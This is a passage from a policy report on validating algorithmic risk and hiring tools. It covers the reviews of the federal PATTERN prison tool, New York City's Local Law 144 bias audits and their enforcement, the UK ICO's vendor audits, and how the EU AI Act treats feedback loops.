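Hester and Labrecque corrected the data and re-estimated the model, which changed 37 of its 60 weights. They then scored all 130,669 people in custody on 28 November 2020 with both versions. The risk level changed for 14,170 people (about 11%). Under the new version, 2,893 people dropped below the line between low and medium risk, and 2,585 rose above it.

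The institute first announced that the Bureau of Prisons would reassess all 14,170 people. It then revised the report and reduced the number to the 1,745 people whose risk level changed when the bureau corrected only the errors in the scoring guide. The Attorney General had not yet approved the new weights, so the department kept using the old ones until it adopted version 1.3 in April 2022, 15 months after the review.

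According to the institute, no one had lost time credits because of the errors, since the pandemic had stopped most prisoners from taking part in programmes. But the bureau also considered PATTERN scores when deciding who could serve their sentence at home during the pandemic. A wrong score could have kept someone in prison, and the review did not estimate how often that happened.

These errors were present from the start and did not come from feedback. The consultants found them by reading the code and comparing it with the scoring forms. Checking accuracy figures would not have revealed them, because the developers had reported AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79 for a model built on the faulty data.

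### The same score, but different risks

The fourth review covers 40,293 people released in the fiscal year that ended in September 2019. It counts someone as reoffending if, within three years of release, police arrest them or they return to federal prison. By that measure, 46.8% of the men and 31.4% of the women reoffended.

The AUCs for the last score before release ranged from 0.745 to 0.776. An AUC of 0.775 means that a randomly chosen man who reoffended would have a higher score than a randomly chosen man who didn't about 78% of the time. The risk levels also separated people well. Among men, 10% of those at minimum risk on the general scale reoffended, compared with 31% at low risk, 59% at medium risk and 78% at high risk.

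But the reviewers found that the same score on the general scale did not mean the same thing for people of different races and ethnic groups.

| Chance of reoffending, compared with white people with the same score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 6.6 percentage points lower | 7.9 lower |
| Hispanic | 4.3 lower | 4.4 lower |
| Asian | 9.3 lower | 9.9 lower, though this could be chance |
| Native American | 12.5 higher | 11.1 higher |

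PATTERN therefore overestimates the risk that Black and Hispanic people and Asian men will reoffend, relative to white people, and underestimates it for Native Americans. Black men's odds of reoffending were 29% lower than those of white men with the same score. Elsewhere in the review, each extra point goes with odds about 5% or 6% higher, so the difference is equivalent to roughly six or seven points. A Black man with 45 points, who is classed as medium-risk, thus has about the same chance of reoffending as a white man with 38 or 39, who is classed as low-risk.

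The violence scale errs in the opposite direction for Black men, who were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be arrested for violence than white men with the same score. Taking points off Black men's scores on both scales would therefore increase the error on the violence scale while reducing it on the other. The law might also forbid scoring people differently by race.

The gap is larger among men who did not reoffend. In this group, PATTERN rated 41% of the Black men (2,994) as medium- or high-risk on the general scale, compared with 19% of the white men (1,172). Part of this gap would exist even if every score meant the same thing for both groups, because a larger share of Black men reoffended. The National Institute of Justice therefore gives more weight to comparing people with equal scores. That comparison is a better test of the scale, but the 41% figure shows more directly who would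 lose out on credits. Both comparisons depend on arrests, which can reflect policing as well as behaviour.

### Finding a fault and fixing it

In April 2022 the Attorney General responded to the racial differences by raising the score at which the general scales classify someone as medium-risk. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) reports that this made more people, and a greater proportion of minority prisoners, eligible for extra credits. But the department acknowledged that the change would "not directly correct" the differences in prediction. Black and white men with the same score still had different chances of reoffending, regardless of the threshold.

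The institute also consulted eight experts, and the Justice Department held two sessions with campaigners, lawyers and researchers. Participants in those sessions suggested, among other things, predicting convictions instead of arrests. In September 2023 the prison bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, to find out whether it could collect conviction data. More than two years later, GAO reported that it was still too soon to tell. Using convictions would exclude arrests that didn't lead to one, but it would introduce a different distortion, because people detained before trial are more likely to plead guilty.

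| Fault | Reported | Response | Position at the latest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong points and threshold in the scoring guide | January 2021 | Bureau corrected its forms | Fixed |
| Faulty data behind the weights | January 2021 | New weights, adopted in April 2022 | Fixed |
| Same score, different risks by race | December 2021 | Higher threshold, expert advice, search for conviction data | Not fixed by January 2026 |
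| Education item scored differently in prisons and in the reviews | March 2023 | None described | Still present in August 2024 |

A last, small fault is that the reviewers have been validating a slightly different tool from the one staff use. A prisoner enrolled in a high school equivalency course loses one point on the men's general scale and three on the women's. The bureau also takes points off for people on the waiting list, but the reviewers count them as not enrolled.

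Faults that had a technical solution were corrected fairly quickly. The racial differences are harder to fix because doing so involves choosing between kinds of fairness that no tool can satisfy together when groups reoffend at different rates. Reviewers have reported the problem repeatedly, but the choice is the Attorney General's to make.

### Four reviews of a world without PATTERN

Each review used old records to calculate the PATTERN scores that people released in earlier years would have received. Even the latest group had all left prison by 30 September 2019, before the bureau began using PATTERN in January 2020, so nobody in any of the samples had gained or lost credit because of a score. The reviews could therefore show whether PATTERN predicted reoffending, but not what happened once prisons acted on its predictions.

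Missing outcomes are less of a problem in these reviews than in bail studies, because federal prisons eventually release most high-scoring prisoners and reviewers can then observe how they behave. However, the fourth review left out people with a detainer, a formal request from another authority to take custody of them. It also left out 2,424 people whose records lacked the assessment needed to calculate a score, mostly because they had entered prison before September 2006.

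The old samples also provide a baseline for later reviews. The overestimate for Black women grew from 6.9 percentage points among people released in 2018 to 7.9 among those released in 2019, and the overestimate for Black men also grew. This might have looked like feedback if PATTERN had been in use, but it wasn't, so PATTERN can't have caused the growth. The National Institute of Justice suggests that changes in arrest rates may explain part of it. A later reviewer who found a growing gap would need to check whether it was growing faster than it did before PATTERN was in use.

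An older scoring system, BRAVO, could still affect PATTERN scores. The bureau uses BRAVO to set prisoners' security levels, and several of PATTERN's items come from it. If people in stricter prisons receive more disciplinary reports for the same behaviour, a high BRAVO score could raise a later PATTERN score. The reviews did not examine this.

One way PATTERN can create feedback is by changing the outcome it predicts. Suppose 100 prisoners are low-risk and 100 are high-risk, and before the tool comes into use, 30 of the first group and 60 of the second reoffend. Because of the tool, the low-risk group then goes to halfway houses early and finds work, and only 25 reoffend. The high-risk group stays in prison longer and loses touch with family, and 65 reoffend. The total is still 90, but the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.70, so the tool would appear in a validation study to have become more accurate.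 The AUC could instead fall if people who leave early miss a programme that would have helped them.

The second route is through the items that make up the score. A man with 43 points on the general scale is medium-risk. Completing one programme lowers his score to 40, which is still medium, and completing a second lowers it to 37, which is low. Only ten programmes and one activity lower the score, and GAO found long waiting lists. Of the 16 prisoners whose files it examined, 10 had waited more than two years for at least one programme. Of all the prisoners it studied, 23% had completed no programme or activity from 2022 to 2024. A prisoner may therefore stay at medium risk because the prison has too few teachers. If that keeps him in prison longer, he has more time to reach the top of the waiting list, but also more time to get disciplinary reports, which add points.

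The reviews examine how scores change during a sentence, because the law requires the tool to include things that prisoners can change. Among men whose general risk level fell between their first and last assessments, 35.5% reoffended within three years of release, compared with 64.8% of those whose level rose. Later scores are therefore informative, but these figures don't show that programmes reduce reoffending, because people who complete them may already be more determined to stay out of trouble. Ageing also accounted for 32% of the average fall in men's general scores.

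### The review that would matter most

According to the fourth review, the next one would cover people released between October 2019 and September 2020, the first group to include people the bureau had scored before release. The institute warned that the pandemic and changes in policing after the unrest of 2020 would make the results hard to interpret.

That review had not appeared by January 2026, when GAO described the August 2024 report as the most recent. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* lists publication dates of January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024. The last two gaps were 15 and 17 months, and another 17 months had passed by the time GAO reported. The first review had also postponed the statistical validation until the department corrected the tool. The publication dates don't support GAO's statement that the institute has validated PATTERN annually,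 as the law requires.

Even the missing review would provide little evidence about time credits. According to GAO, the bureau did not start using credits to release people early until January 2022, and it kept changing the credit calculations and the tools into January 2023. The Justice Department considers people released in fiscal year 2023 the first suitable group for judging the law's effect on reoffending. Their three-year follow-up ended in September 2026, so a proper test has only just become possible.

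Stevenson and Doleac compared people on either side of a threshold in Virginia's sentencing scores, and the same method would be a good way to test whether the credits reduce reoffending. Men with 38 or 39 points are much like men with 40 or 41 but can earn more credits. If they reoffend less often than the small difference in scores would predict, the credits are the likely reason. The reviewer should use scores from the first assessment, because a prisoner who knows he is one point over the threshold may enrol in a programme to lower his score.

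An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 45% and 40% requires about 1,530 people on each side, by the formula used earlier for trial hires. Among men released in 2019, the medium band of the general scale had about 570 people per point. A few years of releases should be enough, even after excluding men who can't earn credits and those whose violence score puts them at medium or high risk anyway. A reviewer could also repeat the comparison separately for Black and white prisoners, although that would take longer.

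Such a study would also need reliable records of what happened to people in prison. GAO judged the data on completed programmes generally accurate, but not the data on who was taking part, waiting or refusing. The data listed one prisoner as joining and completing a six-to-nine-month programme on the same day. Staff might not notice such errors, because they press a button and the computer calculates the reassessment. One staff member told GAO they did not know which factors went into the risk score. The law requires staff to show twice a year that they can use the assessment system competently, but the bureau has no process for this.

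In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a First Step Act Office that reports directly to the bureau's director. The office's duties include overseeing time credits, monitoring compliance and evaluating programmes. The announcement does not mention revalidating PATTERN, which has been the institute's job. However, an office with access to records of both credits and outcomes would be well placed to examine how one affects the other.

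The law's wording partly explains why nobody has done so. It requires statistical validation, a check that the tool includes things prisoners can change, and a comparison of reoffending rates among similarly classified people. The department could meet these requirements every year without checking whether the classification had altered those rates.

### Pretrial tools in California and a prison tool in Catalonia

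California's SB 36, passed in 2019, requires agencies that use a pretrial risk assessment tool to validate it locally at least every three years and publish the study. The Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, must publish yearly data on pretrial release and possible bias.

The local studies lack outcomes for detained defendants, a problem that PATTERN's reviewers largely avoid. Suppose a county finds in two successive studies that 40% of released high scorers missed court, but judges released 60% of high scorers at the time of the first study and only 30% at the time of the second. Judges who release fewer people probably choose those more likely to appear, so the rate of missed court dates would be expected to fall. If it stays at 40%, the tool's scores could have become less accurate, or something could have made it harder to get to court.

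The yearly reports could show the change in release rates if they break releases down by score and county. A reviewer would have to read both documents together and know when the county had changed its tool, thresholds or release policy.

RisCanvi, a risk tool used in Catalonia's prisons, raises the same difficulty. Staff rescore prisoners about every six months, and the results inform decisions about temporary leave and early release. Among other things, the tool predicts whether a prisoner will break the terms of a sentence, for instance by failing to return from leave. A prisoner who never gets leave can't fail to return from it, so a check of that prediction has to rely on prisoners already trusted with leave. Because prisoners are scored repeatedly, RisCanvi is also well suited to a test for the drift in Laufer's urn model. The test could follow prisoners who started with the same score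 and compare those who received leave early with those who did not.

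## What have mandatory bias audits of hiring tools found?

The PATTERN reviews cover one tool at one agency, whereas hiring involves thousands of employers and many vendors. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit of certain screening tools. About half of the audits that researchers have collected show at least one group doing much worse than another. But most of them lack the sex or race of some applicants, and a few use no data from real applicants. The audits also contain almost no information about feedback.

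### Which tools and which numbers

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score or ranking, and that substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion. As Wright, Muenster and colleagues explain in *Null Compliance* (2024), the city counts only three uses as substantial: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

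An employer that bases its decisions 40% on a tool's score, 30% on an interview and 30% on references needs an audit. If it gave 30% to the score and 40% to the interview instead, it wouldn't need one.

An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor compares applicants by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool passes or rejects people, the auditor reports each group's selection rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor reports the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for everyone in the sample. The auditor calculates impact ratios from these rates.

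Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum impact ratio. Most readers compare the results with the four-fifths rule, a 1978 federal guideline that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. If a tool passes 60 of 200 white applicants (30%) and 33 of 150 Black applicants (22%), the ratio is 0.22 / 0.30, or 0.73. To reach 0.8, the tool would have to pass at least 36 of the Black applicants. A ratio above or below 0.8 doesn't settle a discrimination case. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.73, keep using the tool and comply with Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws still apply.

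The scoring rate can hide large differences. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, point out that employers choose their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The scoring rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and those are 16 men and 4 women, the impact ratio at that cut-off is 0.25.

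### What 116 audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues searched for audits from July 2023 to November 2024. The city kept no public collection of them, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours looking through careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discriminatory hiring software, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

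In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. Gerchick and colleagues looked at each set of comparisons separately and found a low ratio in 23% of them. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white group's rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

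The 53% figure sounds worse than a count of individual ratios would. In 13 earlier reports that Wright and colleagues had collected, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Both findings can be true because a single low ratio is enough for a report to count toward the 53%. If 4% of ratios were low and scattered at random, about 71% of reports with about 30 ratios would contain at least one low ratio.

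Chance also produces low ratios in small groups. If a tool treated everyone alike and half of a large comparison group scored above the median, a group of 20 people would still have about a 13% chance of a ratio below 0.8. The law lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids some of these chance findings but often leaves Native American and Pacific Islander applicants without a result.

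Many reports had more basic faults. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. In most of these cases, the cause was that the auditor had compared groups with one that did not have the highest rate. In some tables, the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied.

The data in a report may also have little to do with the employer that published it. Auditors may use test data when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant result, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, and another report used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate, so neither could show how the tool treated real people.

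Three-quarters of the audit reports used historical data from real applicants, but the rules allow auditors to pool several employers' records. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on HireVue tools contained some identical results, probably from the same analysis. Readers usually could not tell how many of the applicants in a report had applied to the employer that posted it. An employer with an unusually strict cut-off could therefore publish a reassuring ratio based mostly on other companies' applicants.

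### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Applicants don't have to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits reported that some had not. Auditors leave these applicants out of the rates they calculate and report how many there were. Several audits left out more people than they included.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing applicants could matter. If n members of a group are known to have applied, s of them passed, and x applicants are of unknown group, then

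s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit is what the group's selection rate would be if all the applicants whose group is unknown belonged to it and failed, and the upper limit is what it would be if they all belonged to it and passed. Dividing each limit by the highest reported selection rate gives a range for the impact ratio.

For example, suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and 25 other applicants did not state their sex.

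| Assumption about the 25 | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 45 / 100 = 45% | 0.90 |
| All women, all rejected | 45 / 125 = 36% | 0.72 |
| All women, all passed | 70 / 125 = 56% | 1.12 |

The audit reports 0.90, but the true figure could be above or below the four-fifths threshold. In the last row, women have the higher rate, so by the city's definition their ratio would be 1 and the men's would be 0.89.

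The employer knows how many of the 25 passed, and Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report this number, but it would still leave the impact ratio uncertain. Suppose 12 passed. If all 25 were women, the women's selection rate would be 57 out of 125, and the impact ratio would be 0.91. If the 12 who passed were men and the 13 who failed were women, the men's rate would be 62 out of 112 and the women's 45 out of 113, and the ratio would again be 0.72. Auditors could determine the ratio only with better information about who the applicants were.

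Missing race data makes selection rates most uncertain for small groups. If 5 of 10 applicants known to be Pacific Islander passed and the race of another 40 applicants was unknown, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

Across the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, up to 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This upper limit assumes that everyone who withheld their race belonged to one group, which is very unlikely. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the share fell to 28%. They doubt that assumption too, because people's reasons for withholding their race may differ between groups. The range between 28% and 70% shows how little the audits can rule out, but it is not evidence that any particular tool discriminates.

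### Most employers publish nothing

Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. Only 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3%) had posted a notice telling candidates about a tool. Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

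Outsiders cannot tell whether the other 373 employers were breaking the law. If the 391 employers resembled the organisations in SHRM's survey, roughly 106 would use AI in recruiting. Some of those would use it only to schedule interviews, and others could avoid the law by giving a score slightly less weight than the interview. An employer might also have sent its notices by email, or posted its audit where the students did not find it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

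Publishing a low ratio also adds to the legal risk described earlier. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more than the fine for not publishing, which is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing one. An employer that expects a bad result therefore has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool. If many employers do this, the published audits will show better results than audits of all the tools in use would.

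Auditors face problems even when an employer wants to comply, because the law places duties on employers but not on vendors. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary, auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said they had difficulty getting the data they needed. They also worried that vague rules let bad actors select favourable data or comply in name only.

### How the city enforced the law

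The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, got no new resources when the law passed, and had received few complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

Six months later the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, called the enforcement system "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had made test calls to the city's 311 telephone line to complain about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to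 complain to the employer. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, though some companies may have had more than one. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

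The way the 32 companies were chosen limits even the Comptroller's finding. They came from lists, compiled at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits. The review could therefore find mistakes among those employers, but it could not show how many others had used a covered tool and published nothing. A validation study based only on people an employer has hired has a similar weakness.

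Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. The department said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited, which suggests the Comptroller was right.

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to send complaints to the right staff, consult the city's technology office, and check whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. However, DLA Piper gives the same main figures.

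Sam Levine, a former senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in January 2026. By November he had more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advised companies to list all their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes a strategy for regulating AI that relies heavily on enforcing existing laws.

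Hiring audits did not appear to be among the department's first priorities under Levine. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) covers those first months and mentions action on hidden fees, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay, but none under Local Law 144. The department did win a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that had charged job seekers illegal fees, so it can pursue hiring cases.

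New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithms affect the hiring and daily work of city employees. It requires only one report, which would describe current practice but not track later changes.

### Why these audits cannot reveal feedback

An audit of one year's applicants cannot show change, so anyone looking for feedback has to compare several reports. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) helps by requiring each summary to include the number of applicants in every group. In the earlier example of a tool that discouraged women from applying, a reader who saw only the impact ratios would think the tool had improved, but could learn from the applicant counts in both reports that 60 fewer women had applied.

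In practice, Gerchick and colleagues' findings suggest that few readers could make such a comparison.

| What a feedback reviewer needs | What the published audits offer |
|---|---|
| Reports from successive years | 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a 2024 counterpart |
| Access to old reports | Some new reports replaced the old ones at the same web address |
| New data each year | Some 2024 reports seem to cover the same period as those from 2023 |
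| The tool's version and starting date | Version often unclear; date of first use missing from 86% of audits |
| The employer's own applicants | Sometimes pooled with other employers' applicants in unknown proportions |
| Later job performance | Not required |

Some of the 12 missing counterparts may have appeared after the researchers stopped looking in November 2024, and some employers may have stopped using the tool. Even the 13 pairs are of limited use for studying feedback, which depends on what each employer does with the scores. Gerchick and colleagues describe only five pairs as audits of a particular employer's use of a tool, and list the others by the tool alone. One of those others covers HiredScore, the product that is now part of the lawsuit against Workday. The researchers could not identify its auditor in either year.

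Pooling data from several employers can make a serious change at one of them almost invisible. Suppose ten employers each receive 100 applications from women, and the number at one employer then falls to 40. That is a 60% drop for that employer, but the pooled total falls only 6%, from 1,000 to 940, which could easily be due to a quiet year.

The scoring rate causes a different problem, because the auditor recalculates the median each time. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women score above the median in the first year, giving an impact ratio of 0.67. After being rejected, 50 of the lower-scoring women do not apply again. The next year's applicants are otherwise the same, so 75 of the 150 score above the new median. If those 75 have the same proportions of men and women as the first year's high scorers, they will be 45 men and 30 women. The women's scoring rate has risen from 40% to 60%,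 and the audit now shows men at a disadvantage even though the tool has not changed.

Without job performance data, an auditor also cannot run an outcome test or check whether managers treat people with low scores differently. Even full compliance with Local Law 144 would not fill these gaps.

### British auditors looked inside the vendors

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, audited companies that supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting candidates, and published its findings in November 2024. The companies took part voluntarily. The ICO examined what personal data the tools collected, where the data came from, and how the companies tested for accuracy and bias.

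The ICO's audits found problems that an impact ratio would not explain. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed people's gender or ethnicity from their names, and some collected far more information than they needed and kept it indefinitely. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them fully or in part.

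The finding about names matters for New York, where auditors might guess at missing demographic data. The ICO considered such guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias and told companies to ask candidates directly. Asking would give better data, but only from candidates willing to answer.

The British approach is better at finding causes, because an auditor can find a filter for excluding certain candidates and have it removed. New York's approach publishes figures for particular tools, which the ICO's summary did not. Neither approach follows applicants through an employer's later decisions, but in June 2025 the ICO announced that it would examine how major employers and recruitment platforms use automated decisions in hiring.

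### Is Local Law 144 a useful first step?

Supporters can fairly say that the city had few earlier laws to learn from. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first in the world to require independent bias audits of algorithms. Wright and colleagues credit the law with creating a market for auditors and making more information public. Without it, Gerchick and colleagues would have had few employers' results to criticise, and nobody would have known how often demographic data were missing.

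Many of the faults also have simple remedies. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public collection of reports, a version number for each tool, and a ban on replacing old reports with new ones. The city could only learn which rules failed by trying some, and places with weaker laws have produced less evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* reports that American states have had difficulty passing bias audit requirements and have often required only disclosure instead.

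A weak audit can do harm if people mistake it for proof that a tool is fair, leaving job seekers worse informed than if they had read nothing. One vendor's public dashboard marked every result green, although the audit had used only test data. Another vendor wrote that its audit ensured that no bias influenced its screening, but did not publish the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it did not know the race or sex of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

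The law was a reasonable experiment, and its results are useful mainly to people designing the next such law. They are much less useful to applicants deciding where to apply or employers checking whether their own tool is fair. The city's refusal to look for employers that publish nothing is harder to defend than the law's original flaws, because by then researchers had shown how few employers were publishing.

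## How could the law require a review that looks for feedback?

The First Step Act and New York City's Local Law 144 both set a timetable and require someone to publish results, but neither requires anyone to check whether a tool's decisions have changed its own data. Lawmakers could add that check to several kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | Trigger | How often | Who reviews | What they record | Who can stop the tool | Sanction |
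|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of each case | A decision, or a complaint about one | Once per case | Frontline reviewer | That case | Nobody at this stage | In Colorado, up to $20,000 per violation |
| Periodic validation | The calendar | Every one to three years | Agency or its researchers | Scores and known outcomes | Head of the agency | Mostly public criticism |
| Published audit | Use of a covered tool | Every year | Auditor paid by the employer | Selection rates and impact ratios | Employer | In New York City, up to $1,500 a day |
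| Continuous monitoring | Use of a high-risk tool | Throughout its use | User organisation and vendor | Logs and incidents | User organisation or regulator | Fines |
| Approval before adoption | A plan to use a tool | Once, unless approval expires | Agency, then the public or elected members | Reasons and evidence | Whoever gives approval | No approval, no tool |
| Liability for not looking | A lawsuit | Whenever someone sues | Court | Whatever the employer kept | Court | Damages |

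Reviewing single cases is the weakest way to find feedback, but it can still produce useful evidence. When an applicant the tool rejected wins an appeal and gets the job, their performance becomes evidence, as long as the employer records it.

### What the EU AI Act says about feedback loops

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a feedback review. Article 15(4), as given in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Vendors must develop these systems to reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations (feedback loops)" and must address any loops that remain.

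The Act defines input data as the data from which a system produces an output, and it defines training data separately. Read literally, the article fits the feature loop best, because that loop changes what the system measures about a person. A court would probably read "input" to include training data as well, because a rule about systems that learn makes little sense if it excludes the data they learn from.

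| Loop | Tool that stays fixed after release | Tool that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Outside Article 15(4) | Covered if "input" includes training data |
| Outcome | Outside | Covered if "input" includes training data |
| Feature | Outside | Covered |
| Individual | Outside | Doubtful, because the new data about the person may be accurate |
| Sampling | Outside | Doubtful, because people who stay away provide no input |

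The article therefore covers none of the five loops when a tool is fixed, although a fixed tool can still have feedback problems. A vendor that retrains its model privately and releases a new version every three months might also argue that each version is fixed. A points table that a clerk could fill in by hand may not be an AI system, because the Act's definition requires a machine that infers how to generate its output.

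Article 10 fills part of the gap. Vendors that train high-risk models must examine their data for possible biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs. This duty applies even if the model is not trained further. A vendor that trained a hiring model on one company's past hires would have to consider whom that company had rejected. But the duty covers only the data used to build and test the system, not what happens at each employer afterwards.

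Some employers may take on a vendor's duties without realising it. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. That could include an employer that uses an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants.

### Monitoring, logs and rights assessments

Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor it according to the vendor's instructions. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the vendor and the authorities. The organisations must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

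A feedback review needs logs that are kept for longer than six months. Suppose an employer scores applicants in January, the new staff start in March, and managers assess them the following March. The employer may delete the January logs in July, eight months before it finds out how well the scores predicted performance. Courts have the same problem, because validation studies usually follow released defendants for a year or two.

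Article 27 requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Most private employers have no such duty when they hire. A court would have to describe whom the tool is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how people would oversee it, and what the court would do if harm occurred. The court must update its assessment if it considers that something has changed, but the article does not require it to look for changes that a feedback problem has hidden.

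The employer whose female applicants fell from 100 to 40 could comply with all of these requirements. If its model doesn't keep learning after deployment, Article 15(4) does not apply, and as an ordinary private company it doesn't need an Article 27 assessment. If the vendor tells it to monitor the impact ratio, the employer sees the ratio improve to 1.0 and has no reason to suspend the tool. By the third year, it may have deleted the first year's logs.

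A partial remedy would not need a new law. Vendors must already warn of foreseeable risks to fundamental rights in their instructions, and user organisations must follow those instructions. If the Act's technical standards required vendors to include a yearly count of applicants by group in the instructions, employers would have to carry it out. However, the standards are late, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives this as one reason for postponing the duties.

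That regulation moved the start date for high-risk hiring and criminal justice tools from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by then are covered only if someone substantially modifies them, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore use an old tool for years without having to meet these duties.

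The regulation also lets more organisations use sensitive data to detect bias, although this change does not require anyone to check for it. The Act previously gave this permission only to vendors of high-risk systems. Vendors of other AI systems and user organisations now have it too, because the EU recognised that the way an organisation uses a system can also cause bias.

### Approval before adoption

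Green would make government agencies justify a tool before they use it. The first of his proposal's two stages is a written report on whether the tool suits the decision and whether people can use it well.

To decide whether the tool is suitable, the agency first checks whether society should ban this use of it, no matter how accurate the tool is. The AI Act, for example, bans predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The agency then considers how much human discretion the decision needs, and whether independent tests show that the tool is accurate, fair and open to inspection.

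| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy tool | The tool can make most or all of the decision | People decide, with the tool's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy tool | People decide, with the tool's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

Bail decisions require much discretion because a judge weighs the risk of release against a person's liberty. Even an accurate tool would therefore need evidence that it improves judges' decisions. Green suggests testing this in laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. The interim results from Dane County would have counted against adopting the PSA there, because seeing its recommendations did not significantly reduce judges' errors. The agency must also plan how to monitor the tool once it is in use, for example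 by checking judges' overrides for racial disparities.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency can't use the tool without approval. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's approval after a public meeting. State and federal agencies could use the procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how it responded.

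This approach puts the burden of proof on the agency, so nobody has to discover a violation years later. Its weakness is that the council votes before the tool has made any decisions that could distort its data. Green's monitoring plan helps, but an approval that expired after three years would help more, because to renew it, the agency would have to show what had changed. The first report should also record a baseline, such as release rates and missed court dates for the previous two years.

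Hiring has no obvious equivalent of a city council. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but not to get their consent, and job applicants are not yet workers. A regulator could approve each vendor's product, but one approval would be weak evidence about its use by thousands of employers with different cut-offs. Green admits that even in government, getting the public to take part in such decisions is still an unsolved problem.

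### American states have chosen notices over tests

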